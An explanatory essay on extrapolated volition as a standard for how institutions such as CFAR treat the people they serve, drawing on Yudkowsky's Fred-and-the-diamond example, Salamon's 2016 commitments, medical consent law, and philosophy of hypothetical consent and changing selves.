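# Extrapolated volition as a standard for how an institution should treat the people it serves

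## What the standard says and where it comes from

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they were free of some of their present limits, such as ignorance of relevant facts. An institution that teaches, advises or cares for people can use this idea as an ethical standard by trying to treat them as they would wish to be treated, judging by the beliefs and values they arrived with. Anna Salamon set out this standard in December 2016 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a small non-profit that ran workshops on thinking and decision-making. She took the term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who had introduced it in 2004 for a very different purpose.

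### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but the person he is asking knows it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because in a sense Fred wants box B even while he is asking for box A.

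Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what is wrong with simply handing Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably regret his choice, whereas box B would satisfy him. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. And if he had known that the diamond was in box B, he would have asked for that box. The example is clear because all four accounts favor giving him box B, but they can disagree in other cases. A patient who learns that she is gravely ill may be unhappier for knowing and may still, when fully informed, choose to have been told.

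*Extrapolation* is the step from the decision to the volition. The helper asks what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was but were otherwise unchanged. In a case this small, people skip the step and say "Fred wants box B". LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky, Salamon and others developed these ideas, gives a household example on its reference page for the term. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but you bring lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelves.

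The helper might be wrong about the lemonade. As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody carries a display of their volition on the back of the neck, so the helper has to construct it from what they know about the person. He also warns that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" does not make it so, since someone could give the same name to imagining Fred replaced with a potted plant and reading wishes from its waving leaves.

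Knowing what Fred would want also doesn't settle what the helper should do. Yudkowsky's helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. Most of these options leave Fred with the diamond, but they are very different ways to treat him, and that difference matters a great deal when the helper is an institution.

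### The 2004 definition

Yudkowsky was not writing about institutions. His question was what goal to give a future AI far more capable than any human, and he thought that simple goals would go badly wrong: an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. His proposal was that the AI should work out what humanity would want and act on that. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), meaning the wishes that humanity's members would share after an extrapolation like Fred's, carried much further. He defined it, "in poetic terms", as our wish under a string of conditions:

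- We "knew more". This is Fred and the boxes: the extrapolation corrects mistakes of fact.
- We "thought faster", which he stretches to cover thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
- We "were more the people we wished we were". People have desires they disown. If Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, yet sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
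- We "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so the AI should model how they would influence one another. It should not picture each of them deciding alone in a padded cell.
- The extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's later wishes depend on choices it has yet to make, the AI should keep the options open and wait.
- Our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it weighs how strongly and how clearly they hold those wishes as well as how many people hold them.
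- The wish is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Only those desires count that the person would want to count.
- It is "interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Yudkowsky uses this last phrase, arbitrarily by his own account, for the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

Several of these conditions make sense only for a whole species. For a single person, the remaining standard is roughly what LessWrong calls extrapolated volition, without the "coherent", meaning what you would decide if you knew more, had time to consider more arguments, or understood yourself better and had more self-control. The arguments must not be "hacking my brain". Some things that would change a person's mind are not arguments at all, and a change of mind produced that way is not evidence of what the person wanted. This proviso was written with a superintelligence in mind, but a teacher with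 a room full of tired and excited students faces a modest version of the same problem.

The LessWrong page presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means and lists related academic theories and methods. One is reflective equilibrium, the method associated with John Rawls and Nelson Goodman of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The page also lists Frank Jackson's moral functionalism and the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which hold that a person's good depends on what a fully informed and rational version of them would want. An institution can adopt Salamon's standard without accepting any of these theories. It only needs to believe that it owes something to the wishes of the people it serves.

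A standard devised for a superintelligence does not obviously carry over to a workshop, though. Yudkowsky imagined the AI might work from a complete readout of Fred's brain, whereas a workshop instructor has at best an application form and some conversation. He also thought people should be far more cautious than an AI about extrapolating one another's wishes, and he warned against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to.

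### CFAR's change of mission

Salamon founded CFAR in 2012 with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. For its first years CFAR had a "cause-neutral" mission, teaching people to think better without favouring any cause to which they might apply the skill. That changed on 3 December 2016, when Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. She wrote that poor collective reasoning held this effort back more than any shortage of people who endorsed the cause. CFAR would therefore work on how people think, alone and together, among the fairly small groups already tackling risks to humanity's future. It had in mind AI researchers and graduate students, people in the effective altruism movement choosing careers, and rationality enthusiasts.

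One heading in the announcement read "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, so CFAR was promising to make people more accurate, not to amplify a message. Some supporters were not reassured. Several told Salamon that they too thought AI safety was incredibly important, and that this was why CFAR should stay neutral, because an open focus on AI would put off people who were wary of the subject and CFAR would lose the variety they brought.

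Salamon answered on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), separating what people had hoped to get from cause neutrality into what CFAR could still provide and what it could not or would not. Two of the promises were fairly concrete. CFAR would include all the information that participants themselves would want to know, even where its staff thought some of it misleading or likely to pull people to the "wrong" conclusions. It would also try to introduce participants to skilled thinkers of any view whom they would want to talk with, and would let participants develop towards whichever side their own thoughts and values led.

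### The commitment in four parts

Her third promise generalises the other two, and it is the standard in full. It has four parts, and the wording of each matters.

Under this standard, CFAR should attempt to "cooperate with each student's extrapolated volition". Cooperating means working alongside a student who still makes her own decisions, whereas the AI in the 2004 paper acts on humanity's wishes by itself. The word "each" means that every student's volition counts separately, at least until two students want incompatible things from the same workshop. CFAR therefore doesn't need to search for the agreement that "coherent" refers to in CEV.

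Salamon then specifies that CFAR should treat students as they would wish "from their initial epistemic vantage point; and with their initial values". A person's initial vantage point is what they know and believe before the institution influences them, and their initial values are what they care about then. This fits slightly poorly with the first part of the standard, because extrapolating usually means adding knowledge, as with Fred, and here Salamon seems to hold knowledge fixed. The most sensible reading is probably that she means a very short extrapolation. A student arrives never having considered how a workshop run by people with strong opinions should handle those opinions, and the staff work out what she would say if asked that morning. They are still extrapolating, because she hasn't said it, but they aren't attributing their own conclusions to her. Her answer may well include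 a wish to be told things she doesn't know.

The third part is that CFAR should do nothing that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". The algorithm is the reasoning or procedure behind what the staff do. If they seat a hesitant student among enthusiasts in the hope that the others' mood will sway her, and this would stop working once she knew why she was sitting there, it is ruled out. Teaching a concept through a worked example is fine because it works just as well when the student knows what the example is for. This requirement is the disclosure test, the only one of the four that Salamon states without the word "attempt".

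Finally, CFAR should try to run workshops that would cause "good people of varied initial views to stably on reflection want to participate". A workshop that appeals only to people who already agree with the staff fails the "varied" condition. One that people love on Sunday evening and regret by Thursday fails the "stably" condition, and one that appeals to them only if they don't think about it fails "on reflection". Because the standard covers only "good" people, the institution need not please people with bad aims, but Salamon does not say who decides which people those are. An institution could therefore dismiss any objection by concluding that the person who raised it was not good.

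Salamon joins the first two parts to the last two with "which is to say", as if they were the same commitment, but they are not quite the same. A course that openly advertises itself as one-sided can pass the disclosure test and still be nothing like what an undecided student would have wished for. It makes more sense to treat the last two parts as checks on the first two. These checks are useful because staff can apply them to a whole practice in advance, without knowing what any particular student thinks or wants.

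### Wishes about treatment and wishes about outcomes

All of this concerns how a student would wish to be *treated*, which is different from the result she would wish to end up with. Fred's case hides the difference because Fred cares only about the diamond. An exchange beneath Salamon's post illustrates the difference. One reader did not understand the promise about information, and another explained it with an invented example. Bob, a libertarian who wants low, flat taxes, asks Alice, a social democrat who believes in redistributive taxation, what she knows about a question of government policy. She could give him all the evidence she can find for her own position, all the relevant information she has, or the information that someone with Bob's preconceptions would find credible. The commenter called the first option tempting and took Salamon to be promising the second or even the third.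 The reply was that CFAR "will seriously attempt this".

Suppose Alice believes that Bob would come to support redistribution if he knew everything she knows. If she aims for the outcome that a better-informed Bob would want, the one-sided answer seems to help him, because it quickly leads him to the opinion he would hold anyway (the equivalent of box B). If she aims to treat Bob as he would wish, she has to ask how Bob, as he is now, would want her to answer. He would almost certainly want to hear the case for low taxes as well, and to know which way she leans. The one-sided answer is then wrong *even if Alice is right about taxes*. An institution that follows the standard can't use its confidence in a conclusion to justify pushing people towards it, and it can decide how to behave without first settling who is right.

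(The two can coincide. Some people want to be treated in whatever way gets them the result, and would be annoyed by a balanced survey of the arguments. But then it is the person who has handed over the choice of means.)

None of Alice's three options matches Salamon's promise exactly. When Alice gives "all the relevant information", she decides what is relevant, but Salamon promised to include what students would want to know even where the staff thought it irrelevant. When Alice gives only what Bob would find credible, she may leave out things he would disbelieve but still want to hear.

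### What CFAR would not promise

The standard covers how CFAR treats people who come to a workshop. It does not cover whom to invite or what to teach, and CFAR declined to be neutral on those choices. Salamon wrote that supporters might hope CFAR would emphasise every use of rationality equally and aim its workshops evenly at all people, but that it was too small to pursue every opportunity without "horrible dilution" and without missing the most useful ones. Her list of refusals also seems to have dealt with whether staff should have opinions at all. One sympathetic reader replied to its first item that it would be a bad idea for staff to pretend to have no viewpoints, or for an organisation to hide the ones it has. The reader still wanted CFAR to take no view where it did not need one, since that would help it keep the promise about information.

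In a footnote, Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up" several times, most notably with Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She attributed most of these lapses to poor planning, not scheming, and expected to do better with a simpler mission. Smith and Galef were colleagues rather than students, but they had joined on one understanding and found themselves working under another, which is the kind of failure the standard is meant to prevent.

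Her promises did not satisfy one donor, who replied that he or she would probably stop giving. The donor argued that if CFAR's official view is that AI risk matters most, and its staff spend nearly all their working and social hours with people who agree, they will be enormously tempted to discover and promote only those methods of reasoning that support the view. Students will then get stunted tools. The donor added that this could happen even if the staff somehow kept perfect intellectual honesty, because people who share a priority may also share habits of thought, and have only those to teach. The standard directly addresses the first concern, that staff will steer students. It does not resolve the second, because staff can tell a student everything she would want to know, hide nothing about their methods, and still fail her by missing something they never thought to look for.

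## When to follow what people ask for and when not to

An institution could simply do what people ask instead of guessing at their extrapolated wishes. These stated preferences are a good guide, partly because anyone can check whether staff followed them and staff don't have to work out what someone else is thinking. Extrapolated volition departs from stated preferences only because people sometimes ask for things that won't get them what they want. That gives staff a reason to question a request, but also an excuse to ignore one, so they need a way to tell when to do as a person asks.

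### Three ways a request can miss

Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. This kind of mistake is the easiest to correct, because Fred and his helper disagree only about where the diamond is, and the helper could tell him that in one sentence.

People also ask for a means when they care only about the end. Yudkowsky's planner knows where the banana is, and his elaborate rig might work, but three ropes and a teddy bear would do. A helper who fetches everything on his list follows the request but wastes his afternoon. Teachers constantly get requests like this. A student who asks for a reading list on a career may want to decide whether to enter it, and an hour with someone who does the job might help her more than ten books. Staff can find out by asking what the list is for. They shouldn't assume they know, since people sometimes value the means for its own sake.

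Sometimes a person never thinks to ask, so there is no request to correct. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in October 1999. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) records that women with diabetes who deliver vaginally have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, where the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the pelvis. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her this. McLellan said in evidence that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked, but patients can hardly ask about a complication they have never heard of. Complications during the delivery left the baby with severe disabilities. Montgomery argued before the Supreme Court, as part of her case, that someone should have told her about the risk and the alternative of a planned caesarean section.

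A person can have clear wishes about a subject that is new to them. In one version of Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. He would still not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips. Similarly, the risk of shoulder dystocia matters to a pregnant woman who has never heard of it, because she cares about her baby's safety.

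In all of these cases the person's values stay the same. The reference page *Normative extrapolated volition* adds examples in which the wish itself might change. You want revenge on the Capulet family, but someone could talk you out of it by explaining at length what revenge does to civilizations. You want green shoes outlawed and believe your motive is good, but you would change your mind if you could see how bitter you are towards the people who wear them. A helper can certainly offer the long talk about revenge. Acting as though the talk had already happened and succeeded is harder to justify, because the helper would be relying on replies he had only imagined.

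### Six ways to help Fred

Yudkowsky lists six things a helper could do for Fred but does not rank them. Here they are in order of how much of the decision each leaves to Fred, from most to least.

| Response | What Fred still decides | What the helper decides for him |
|---|---|---|
| Open both boxes and let him look | Which box to take, having seen for himself | Nothing |
| Advise him to ask for box B | Which box to take, and whether to believe the advice | Nothing, though Fred has only the helper's word |
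| Let him make his mistake | Which box to take, on a false belief | That he should have a lesson now and not the diamond |
| Hand him box B | Whether to keep it or insist on box A | Which box he gets unless he objects |
| Destroy box A | Whether to take box B or nothing | That he cannot have box A |
| Secretly move the diamond into box A | Which box to name, without knowing that it no longer matters | The outcome, and that Fred should not know about it |

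Letting Fred make his mistake might seem to belong at the top, since he gets exactly the box he asked for. But the helper knows where the diamond is and keeps quiet in order to teach him to choose carefully, and Fred did not ask for a lesson. (If he had said that he wanted to work it out for himself, silence would be the best response on the list.)

Moving the diamond is the most tempting option because Fred gets both the box he requested and the diamond he wanted, and he will probably never complain. But he will also think he guessed well, and he may guess again when nobody is there to help. Since he doesn't know that anyone intervened, he can't tell the helper if they misread him. The helper can avoid most of this problem by telling him what they did.

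One good reason to inform Fred before acting in his place is that the helper may be wrong. Suppose Fred wanted box A all along because his grandmother made it. If the helper opens both boxes, Fred still takes box A and has lost nothing, but if the helper burns box A with the flamethrower, it is gone. The helper can open the boxes without being right about where the diamond is or what Fred cares about, but has to be right about both to choose correctly for him.

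The other reason to inform Fred is that his helper then no longer has to extrapolate what he wants. An informed wish is what a person would choose, with their present values, if they knew the relevant facts. Fred's helper can only estimate this wish until Fred looks in the boxes, and after that it is whatever Fred asks for.

People also often argue for informing others on the grounds that ignorance makes a person's choices less autonomous. James Stacey Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. On his view, Fred's choice of box A is as much his own as any other choice he makes. Taylor may be right, but there is still a case for opening the boxes, because Fred wants the diamond and would therefore want to know where it is.

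### What to tell people

Staff who agree to inform people first must still choose what to tell them, and an institution with strong opinions can greatly influence them through that choice. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon promises to include whatever students would want to know, even if staff judge it misleading, think it irrelevant, or expect it to lead students to the "wrong" conclusions (the quotation marks are hers).

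According to the Legal Action Group's case summary, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Mrs Montgomery's doctor did not warn her of the risk because most women who heard about it opted for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. She may well have been right that Mrs Montgomery would do the same, but that was a reason to warn her. If most women choose differently once they hear about a risk, it is clearly something they would want to know, and a doctor who can predict the change has excellent evidence of that.

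In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the court held that an adult of sound mind has the right to decide which of the available treatments to have, if any. According to a summary of the case by PNBA, an association of barristers, a doctor must disclose a risk if a sensible patient in the same situation would probably think it mattered, and courts rather than medical experts decide whether a risk meets that test. Under both this test and Salamon's promise, the importance of information is judged from the listener's position, not the professional's.

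Her promise to include misleading information makes sense, even though nobody wants bad information, because staff who call an argument misleading are judging it by their own view of the subject. A student who arrived doubting that view has no reason to let them make that judgment for her in private. She would want to see the argument and also hear why the staff think it is a bad one, and they can give her both. The promise doesn't oblige them to present a claim they believe is false as though it were true, or to fill a workshop with every objection anyone has raised, because very few students would want either.

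The three ways Alice could answer Bob's question about government policy also differ in how much of the judgment they leave to him. He can weigh the evidence himself if she tells him everything relevant. If she tells him only what favors her own view, she has weighed it for him, much as the helper who hands Fred box B does for Fred, except that Bob may think he has heard all the relevant evidence.

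The policy of telling Bob what he would find credible is harder to judge, because Alice could follow it for opposite reasons. She might include economists she finds unconvincing, since Bob trusts them and would want to hear from them, and he would thank her for doing so. Or she might search his favorite authors for the few passages that support redistribution, knowing that he will be less critical of authors he likes, and he would be annoyed to discover how she had picked them.

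A footnote to the example suggests a simple check on Alice's policy. The commenter who invented Alice and Bob flipped a coin to decide which of them would do the asking, so Alice can consider whether she would be content with her policy if Bob were answering her instead. The reply accepting the example, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, gives a similar reason for adopting such a policy, saying that it "seems required for cooperation and good epistemic hygiene". Epistemic hygiene means habits that keep people from passing errors on to one another.

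### Whether it matters that someone would have agreed

When staff can't inform someone in time, they may want to say that the person would have agreed. Actual consent is agreement that a person gives. Informed consent is actual consent from someone who knows the facts that matter to the decision, and Mrs Montgomery had no chance to give it. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give if asked, and philosophers disagree about how much it can justify.

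In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was mostly skeptical of appeals to hypothetical agreement. He was writing about John Rawls, who defended two principles of justice by arguing that rational people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin argues that the fact that you signed an actual contract is a strong reason to hold you to it, even if you misjudged your interests at the time. A hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", he says, so it provides no such reason.

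He illustrates this with a poker game. Halfway through a hand, the players find that the deck is one card short. You propose throwing in the hand, but I refuse because I am about to win. You could tell me that I would have accepted this rule if someone had suggested it before we started. That may be true, but your real argument is that the rule is fair, and my imaginary agreement adds nothing to it. Likewise, staff who tell a student that she would have agreed to an exercise if they had explained it are really saying that the exercise is good for her. They might as well say so and let her reply.

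Dworkin also imagines owning a painting whose value he doesn't know. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. On Wednesday, nobody can fairly make him sell it for $100 just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. The example counts against staff who answer a student's objection by telling her that she would have agreed when she arrived, if she has learned something since then, but not against Fred's helper, who asks what Fred would choose if he knew *more*.

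Dworkin allows one kind of exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether the man would accept a transfusion if he were awake. If there is every reason to think he would, that helps justify the transfusion, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns it. He lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, tries to explain why cases like the bleeding man's are different. He takes the doubts about hypothetical consent seriously, comparing it to offering a thirsty person hypothetical water. He also considers the objection that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. If an unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems enough to justify it without her imagined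 agreement.

Enoch answers that the doctor doesn't need to know why she would agree. She might agree because she fears death, loves life, obeys doctors blindly or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all of these cases and impermissible when she would refuse, then the fact that she would agree does justify it. He thinks this answer is more promising where the condition is "if she were conscious" or "if he were well informed" than where it is "if he were rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already mean asking which reasons are good. Staff should be wary of the same problem when they tell a student "you would agree if you were thinking clearly", which can easily mean only that they disagree with her. When they say "you would agree if you knew this", they appeal to her own reasons.

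To find out when hypothetical consent is enough, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He finds two concerns that are both called autonomy. One is *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over what is yours to decide. In his deliberately trivial example, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments involves salt, but it is his dinner. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even if he would have chosen differently under other conditions.

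*Nonalienation* is being able to live by your own deep commitments. Enoch compares two unconscious patients, each of whom would refuse a transfusion if awake. One is terrified of needles and sees the fear as something to overcome. The other is a Christian Scientist who would refuse because of a religious commitment she regards as part of who she is. Enoch thinks doctors may give blood to the frightened patient, because that refusal would have been superficial. He isn't sure what they should do for the Christian Scientist, but he is sure that giving her blood is more troubling, because acting against so deep a commitment is a kind of assault on her self. Hypothetical consent can therefore answer a worry about nonalienation, but not one about sovereignty.

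### The competent adult who still says no

If an awake, competent adult has heard the staff's argument and refuses, then on Dworkin's account the staff add nothing to their case by claiming that she would agree under better conditions. That claim only repeats their reasons, which she has already heard and rejected. The exception for the bleeding man doesn't apply either, because it covers only people who would have said yes at the time.

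On Enoch's account, sovereignty protects a person's refusal as long as the decision is hers to make. Nonalienation protects it further if she refuses out of a deep commitment, but adds little if she refuses out of a fear she wishes she didn't have. Enoch leaves open whether doctors may save a conscious patient who refuses blood only because she fears needles. An institution should hesitate to override refusals on such grounds, because its staff would have to decide which refusals are really the person's own. In a footnote, Enoch suggests that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. Workshop instructors are no better placed to do so, and lives are rarely at stake in their work.

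Ordinary opinion also seems to favor sovereignty. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk abstract from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, describes a series of studies in which people considered consent valid as long as the person had the capacity to decide, even if she didn't make the particular decision rationally or authentically. The studies were about consent, not refusal, and a survey can't settle an ethical question. But extrapolated volition depends on how people wish others to treat them, so their views about whose decisions should count are relevant evidence.

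A decision can still be suspect. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) starts from the thought that consent is both very important and often suspicious, then discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. A student who declines help because she has never received useful help might be an example. Staff can offer her something better and still leave the decision to her.

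Yudkowsky reaches a similar rule from more practical premises. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", Yudkowsky thinks others should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives for "their own good". The rule assumes that Fred really has heard the argument. Yudkowsky describes another Fred who refuses to consider that box B might hold the diamond or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition muddled, meaning that it contradicts itself. Staff shouldn't resolve the contradiction by picking whichever half they prefer. They can keep asking him, without pressing the argument, what he would like them to do if he turns out to be wrong, and treat any answer as his instruction.

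Institutions can fail to use the instructions people leave. The European Court of Human Rights' *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) concerns a Jehovah's Witness who registered an advance directive and a lasting power of attorney in 2017, both refusing blood even if her life was in danger. Doctors gave her transfusions during emergency surgery in 2018. The court's *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024) found a violation of her right to private life because the process for authorizing the treatment had left out essential information about her recorded wishes. Anyone who means to act on what a person would have said should first check whether that person left instructions.

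But Yudkowsky does not extend his rule to every request. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway once Fred orders it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet. The staff of an ordinary institution have less power than a genie, but they too can distinguish between leaving a person alone and carrying out that person's orders. They should not do something to a student if she refuses it, but they are not obliged to take part in something they think will do serious harm because she asks them to.

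### A rule for staff

Staff should do what a person asks when the request concerns that person's own life or their own part in the program, and the person has had the chance to learn what the staff know about it. If someone refuses something, staff should stop immediately, even if they think the refusal rests on a mistake, and they can then offer to explain why. Staff can decline to give help they aren't willing to give, but they should say so and not quietly provide something else.

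If staff know something that would probably change a person's request, and there is time to say it, they should say it and ask again. They may supply a fact, ask what the request is for, or raise a question the person has not thought of. They should do this properly and then accept the answer. New information is a good reason to reopen the subject, but repeating an argument the person has already rejected is just pressure. Some people would rather not hear the information, and staff can respect that request too.

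Staff should rarely act on a wish that nobody has expressed, except in matters as small as the lemonade, where a friend can hand back the glass. In anything more serious, they should do so only if they cannot ask the person in time, they have looked for earlier instructions or refusals and found none, and the person's present view differs from the imagined one because of a plain fact, not a change of values. Even then, they should do as little as they can and tell the person afterwards.

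Enoch gives an example in which extrapolated volition might justify only a brief intervention. You are about to walk onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A stranger knows, but you share no language and the interpreter has not arrived, so the stranger physically holds you back. Enoch thinks this may be permissible, since you would have changed your plans if you had known. The stranger has reason to hold you until the interpreter can explain about the bridge, and after that the decision is yours.

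## Which point in time counts: before or after the institution has changed the person

The stranger at the bridge does not change your values, so you judge the intervention afterwards by the same values you had before it. But people who spend a week at a workshop or four years at a college often come out with different values, and sometimes that is why they went. If the staff then ask whether they are glad they came, their answer depends partly on how the staff changed them. Salamon's standard avoids this problem by using students' *initial* vantage point and *initial* values.

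### Why approval afterwards proves little

Suppose a hundred people finish a course that tends to change people's career aims. Nobody told them this beforehand, and 30 of them would have declined to enroll if they had known. Afterwards, 90 say they approve of how the staff treated them and 10 disapprove, so at least 20 of the 30 must be among those who approve. A survey at the end would count these people as successes even though the staff went against the wishes they arrived with.

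The staff can still learn something from the graduates' approval on matters where the course has not changed how graduates judge, such as whether the teaching was clear or the rooms were cold. Approval is much weaker evidence about the new career aims, because the graduates now judge the change in their aims by the aims the course gave them.

Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, examines the same mistake in people deciding for themselves, who conclude that they may do something because they will be glad they did it. His example is Deborah, who wants a baby and is carrying a virus. A child she conceives now will have an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child she conceives in three months will be at no risk. She clearly ought to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap them for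 any other, and so she will be glad she didn't wait.

Pettigrew finds two faults in her reasoning. It ignores her current strong preference for the healthy child. It also compares the two children only from the viewpoint of a mother who favors the child she already has and loves, when she would be just as glad about the other child if she waited. She should instead compare how much she would value her life in each case, by the values she would have in that case.

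The same is probably true of the graduates. If the 20 had stayed away, most of them might have kept their old careers and been glad of that too, so their contentment now doesn't show that the course made them better off.

Later regret is unreliable for a similar reason. In an example of Pettigrew's, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would then think the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. A good writing course could easily leave its students embarrassed by everything they wrote there, but their embarrassment would not show that anyone had treated them badly.

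### Whose judgment should count

The case for the *later self* is that she has taken the course, has more experience than the person who enrolled, and has to live with the results. Judged by later selves, the invented course served 90 out of 100 people well. But relying on the later self alone has odd results. Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between a job in conservation, which suits her as she is, and one in the police, which would frustrate her. She expects police work to make her value conformity more, after which it would suit her very slightly better than conservation does now. If only the later self counts, Aneri should join the police for the sake of values she does not have and does not want to acquire.

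The *present self* is the person as she is when the question is asked. On the first morning she is the same as the earlier self, but by the third day the staff may have changed her. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) gives a good account of why others should normally follow her current values rather than her old ones. Values involve beliefs about what is worthwhile, and weighing her old values alongside her new ones would ignore the fact that she has revised those beliefs.

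Consulting a person's present self settles how staff should treat her from now on. If she arrived wanting to be a lawyer and now wants to teach, they should help her to teach. But whether they were right to change what she wants is a separate question. Suppose they consult only her present self and change her a little every day. She may approve of each change because of the one before, and by the end of the week she could have changed in a way she would have refused on Monday.

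The staff may also mistake pressure for a change of values. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have not changed and that fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda, by contrast, converts in front of Michelangelo's Pietà when she believes she has many years to live. When she is later dying after a car accident, she asks for a priest, and her request expresses what she now values. A student who promises on the last night of an intense workshop to change her career could be like either of them, so staff would do well not to ask for promises that night.

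The earlier self is the only one whose judgment the staff have not influenced. She also decides whether to enroll, relying on what they tell her. Judged by their earlier selves, the invented course failed 30 people. The obvious remedy is to tell all hundred people before they enroll that the course tends to change career aims, and let them decide. Some who would have been happy with the result will then stay away, and an institution that follows the standard has to accept this.

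Pettigrew would count every self. He thinks of a person as something like a corporation whose past, present and future selves are its members, with the present self acting for all of them as chief executive. To choose well, she should pick the option *a* with the highest value V(a):

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αᵢ(s) Uᵢ(a, s)

Here *s* is one way things might turn out, including how her values develop, and P(s | a) is how likely she now thinks *s* is if she chooses *a*. Uᵢ(a, s) is how much her self at time *i* values that outcome, and αᵢ(s) is the weight she gives to that self. The weights for each outcome add up to 1. She averages how her selves would value each outcome, then averages the results across outcomes, weighted by probability.

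The weight given to each of a person's selves can decide whether she should take the course. Suppose one of the graduates who would have declined but now approves has an earlier self who values taking it at −4, a self halfway through who values it at +1 and a later self who values it at +6, while all of them value staying away at 0. With equal weights, the course scores +1, so she should take it. If the earlier self has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, it scores −1, so she should stay at home.

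Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on how much weight a person gives her different selves. He suggests that she should give more weight to selves with whom she is closely connected, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices that one self made for another. A past self can therefore have a claim on her. He compares this claim to that of Roshni's late grandmother, who gave up her own interests to educate Roshni. Roshni can reasonably let her grandmother's wishes tip her towards going to university. The person who saved up for the course and spent a month on it made the same kind of sacrifice.

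In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that in retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself. The more fiercely the retired Fernando would object, the further his values are from Fernando's present ones, and the less weight they get in his decision now. If this is right, then the more a course changes someone's values, the less her later approval should count when she decides whether to enroll.

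The method requires putting the values of different selves on one scale, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can do so. The result can also depend on how finely a person describes the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If he counts becoming her parent as a single outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted Sophie, and allows for how his values would shift as he got to know her, adopting scores 0. His answer is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about, which would be hard for someone filling in an enrollment form. The method is also meant for people choosing on their own behalf, and staff who set the weights for a student could use it to justify nearly anything they wanted to do to her.

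### What the earlier self cannot know

The best argument against relying on the earlier self comes from L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and also changes what she cares about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one would be like for her, so she cannot work out beforehand how much she would value it. Pettigrew has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt. He has watched friends come to value time with a new child above time with their friends, but this has not settled what he should do.

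If Paul is right, the 30 people who would have declined the course would have turned down something they did not understand. But that doesn't make their later selves fair judges, because they know what the new career is like but may never find out what the old one would have been like after ten years.

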